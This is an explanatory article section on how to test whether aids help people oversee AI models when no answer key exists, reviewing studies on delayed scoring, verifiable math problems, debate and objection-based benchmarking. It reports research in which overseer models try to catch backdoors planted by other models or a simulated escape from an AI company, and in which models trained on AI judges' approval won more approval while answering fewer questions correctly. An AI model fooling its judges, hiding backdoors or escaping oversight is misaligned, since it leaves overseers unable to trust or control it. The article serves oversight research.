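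Sometimes the answer can be found only by investigating. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned research ideas, some written by experts and others by an AI. The projects took an average of 103 hours each. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects on a ten-point scale.

| Overall score | Before the work | After the work |
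|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Experts who read only the proposals had rated the AI ideas significantly higher than the human ones. After the ideas were carried out, the human ideas scored higher, though not significantly. An aid that helped people pick the proposals experts liked best could therefore have led them to choose worse projects. Finding this out took about 4,400 hours of work, and the final scores were still opinions, though reviewers had seen experimental results.

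The main weakness of delayed scoring is that it only works for questions whose answers arrive soon enough. Schoenegger and colleagues deliberately chose questions that would resolve quickly. If the answer takes five years, the aid will probably be obsolete before anyone can score it.

### Problems whose solutions are easy to check

Finding a graph with a rare property may take years, but a program may confirm in seconds that a given graph has it. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents 113 mathematical problems of this kind, most of them unsolved. *OEIS Open* (2026) points out that open problems have another advantage, because their solutions cannot get into an AI's training data before somebody solves them.

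To test an aid this way, researchers would ask an AI for solutions, have raters judge them with and without the aid, and run the checking program only afterwards. Elasky and colleagues did much the same in their debate experiments on programming and logic, though with problems that already had solutions. They hypothesize that their findings extend to subjects without automatic checks.

Few open problems are suitable, because the vast majority ask for a proof of a general statement, not for an object that a program can test, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Proof assistants such as Lean make many more problems suitable, because they check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Someone still has to translate the problem into that language correctly, or a valid proof may be of a different statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of formally stated problems,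 therefore includes easy special cases. If someone disproves a case that should be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong.

Even with more problems, researchers would have to withhold the checking program from raters and assume the results apply to problems without one. The questions would be much harder than exam questions, but they would still be limited to those whose answers a program can check.

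### Harder questions and wider gaps

Researchers can also measure how an aid's benefit changes as questions get harder, or as the AI becomes more capable than its overseer, and then extend the trend to cases nobody can score. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this for capability, using four games in which one AI model oversees another. In one game, the overseer judges a debate. In another, it looks for a backdoor, a hidden fault that the other model has put into a program. The other two are Mafia, in which players try to identify a secret enemy, and a simulated escape from an AI company.

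They gave each model one rating as an overseer, *E*<sub>G</sub>, and another as the model trying to defeat oversight, *E*<sub>H</sub>. As in chess ratings, the overseer's chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind succeeds about 9% of the time. The researchers then related each rating to the model's general ability *g*, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. They assumed that

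*E*(*g*) = *E*<sub>1</sub> + *α*(*g* − *g*<sub>1</sub>)

between two levels of ability, *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub>, and that the rating is constant below *g*<sub>1</sub> and above *g*<sub>2</sub>. The slope *α* differs between games and roles. In the main debate test, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not. With backdoors, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

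The researchers used these fits to estimate the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points higher in general capability. They allowed a chain of oversight, in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one that then becomes the next overseer, and used the number of steps that made success most likely.

| Game | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
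| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the others. The tested models had general scores between 1103 and 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations that assume the straight part of each fitted line continues. The researchers' model allows the line to go flat, and data from a narrow range may not show where. Much stronger models now exist, so researchers could test the prediction directly, at least on questions with known answers.

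The ranking of two aids can also change with the strength of the judge, so a study with one judge can give the wrong ranking for another. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which AI advisers work through their disagreement together. The new method beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones.

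The capability gap may not be the right thing to measure. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to win the approval of AI judges on school mathematics. Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers were fooled less (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation between being fooled and the capability gap was −0.30, with an interval that included zero. There were too few pairings to separate the two explanations. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the model they judged, which is the reverse of the situation that worries people most.

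### Answers that survive objections

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare AI models when people cannot write hard enough questions or supply the answers. The method relies on the idea that a person who cannot check a fifty-page proof may still be able to check whether one step fails.

1. One model, the questioner, writes a question and its own answer.
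2. All the other models look for faults in both. A single upheld objection removes the question.
3. Another model, the answerer, answers the question. If it gives up, the questioner wins.
4. The questioner accepts the answer or objects to it. An objection must identify a specific fault and include evidence that someone can check from a short excerpt, such as a counterexample.
5. The two models can debate the objection for up to five turns each.
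6. The models not involved in the dispute vote on it. Unless they agree unanimously, a person decides whether that one objection is valid.

An answer survives if no one shows that it contains an error or omits something needed to check it. A question is dropped if an objection shows that it is ambiguous or inconsistent, and so is any dispute that nobody can resolve. Whether an answer survives depends on the critics, the judges and how much effort they may spend, so an answer that survives today may fail against better critics later.

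The scores come from a statistical model in which

*P*(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*β* − *α* − *δ*)</sup>).

Here *β* is the answerer's strength, *α* is the questioner's strength, and *δ* is how much harder the question is than the same questioner's other questions. Nobody has to label each question's difficulty in advance.

Marro and colleagues tested the method with eight models and 352 questions across 44 areas of mathematics. The check on questions left 1,897 of the 2,464 pairings of a question and an answerer, and answerers won 1,226 of those. The method's ranking of the models broadly matched their results on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. Scores fitted to some of the questions predicted the outcomes on others with 92.2% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for always predicting the more common outcome.

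The ranking hardly changed when AI models, including the weak GPT-3.5, replaced the human adjudicators. The researchers take this as a sign that a judge can be much weaker than the models it assesses. However, people had decided only 44 of the more than 600 objections to answers. If the replacement affected only those 44, the ranking could not have changed much.

Better evidence that specific errors are easier to judge comes from Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They had an AI model assess solutions to research-level mathematics problems without the reference solutions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 at telling good solutions from bad ones and 0.90 at telling whether a proposed error was real and serious. The two scores come from different sets of items, so the comparison is not exact.

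The same study shows that surviving the method can be weak evidence that a solution is valid. When the researchers allowed their method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions, it rejected 58% of invalid ones. If 10 of 100 proposed solutions were valid, about 9.5 valid solutions and 38 invalid ones would survive, so four out of five surviving solutions would be wrong. Nie and colleagues therefore use the method to reduce the number of solutions that experts must review, not to replace the experts.

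### An error that everyone shares

Suppose all the models in Marro and colleagues' method have learned the same false theorem. The questioner uses it in its own answer, and no model objects. The answerer makes the same mistake, the questioner accepts the answer, and the answerer wins. The method therefore scores the question as easy. Marro and colleagues recognise that an answer can survive either because the question was easy or because the critic missed an error.

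If models answer 80% of questions correctly and share an undetected error on another 10%, 90% of their answers can survive. The ranking may still be right, because every model gains equally, but anyone who treats survival as correctness will be wrong about a ninth of the surviving answers. The problem is worse when one model answers correctly and the others object on the basis of the false theorem, because judges who believe the theorem may uphold the objection and take points from the only model that is right.

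Marro and colleagues looked for undetected errors by comparing surviving answers to the same question. A stronger AI model judged that 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.23%) contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each pair must be wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% between the strongest models. The researchers see this as a sign that stronger models let fewer errors through. But two models that make the same mistake do not contradict each other, so the low rate could also mean that the strongest models make similar mistakes.

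The method ranks models, but researchers could adapt it to test an oversight aid. Raters would judge answers with and without the aid, and researchers would count how many of the accepted answers in each condition are later refuted by a valid objection. The critics should include people and come from different developers than the aid. Otherwise, the aid could score well because the critics miss the same errors it does.

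### Agreement, confidence and satisfaction

When there is no answer key, it is tempting to measure something else about the raters. Agreement between them is an obvious choice, but it is compatible with very different levels of accuracy. If two independent raters each choose correctly between two answers with probability *p*, they agree with probability

*p*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>.

Two independent judges choosing between two answers agree 82% of the time when each is right 90% of the time, and also when a misleading aid makes each wrong 90% of the time. Discussion can make agreement even less informative. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, minorities who started out correct gave up their answers more often than mistaken minorities adopted the correct one, even when the correct minority was more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

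Judges' confidence is no more dependable. Carro and colleagues found that highly confident judgements after a debate were more reliable. But in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), accuracy did not differ meaningfully with confidence, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Researchers needed the answers to discover which pattern applied.

Satisfaction mainly shows that an output is convincing. In one of Wang's pairings, training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. A drop in approval or agreement can still be a useful warning, because when two raters give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong.
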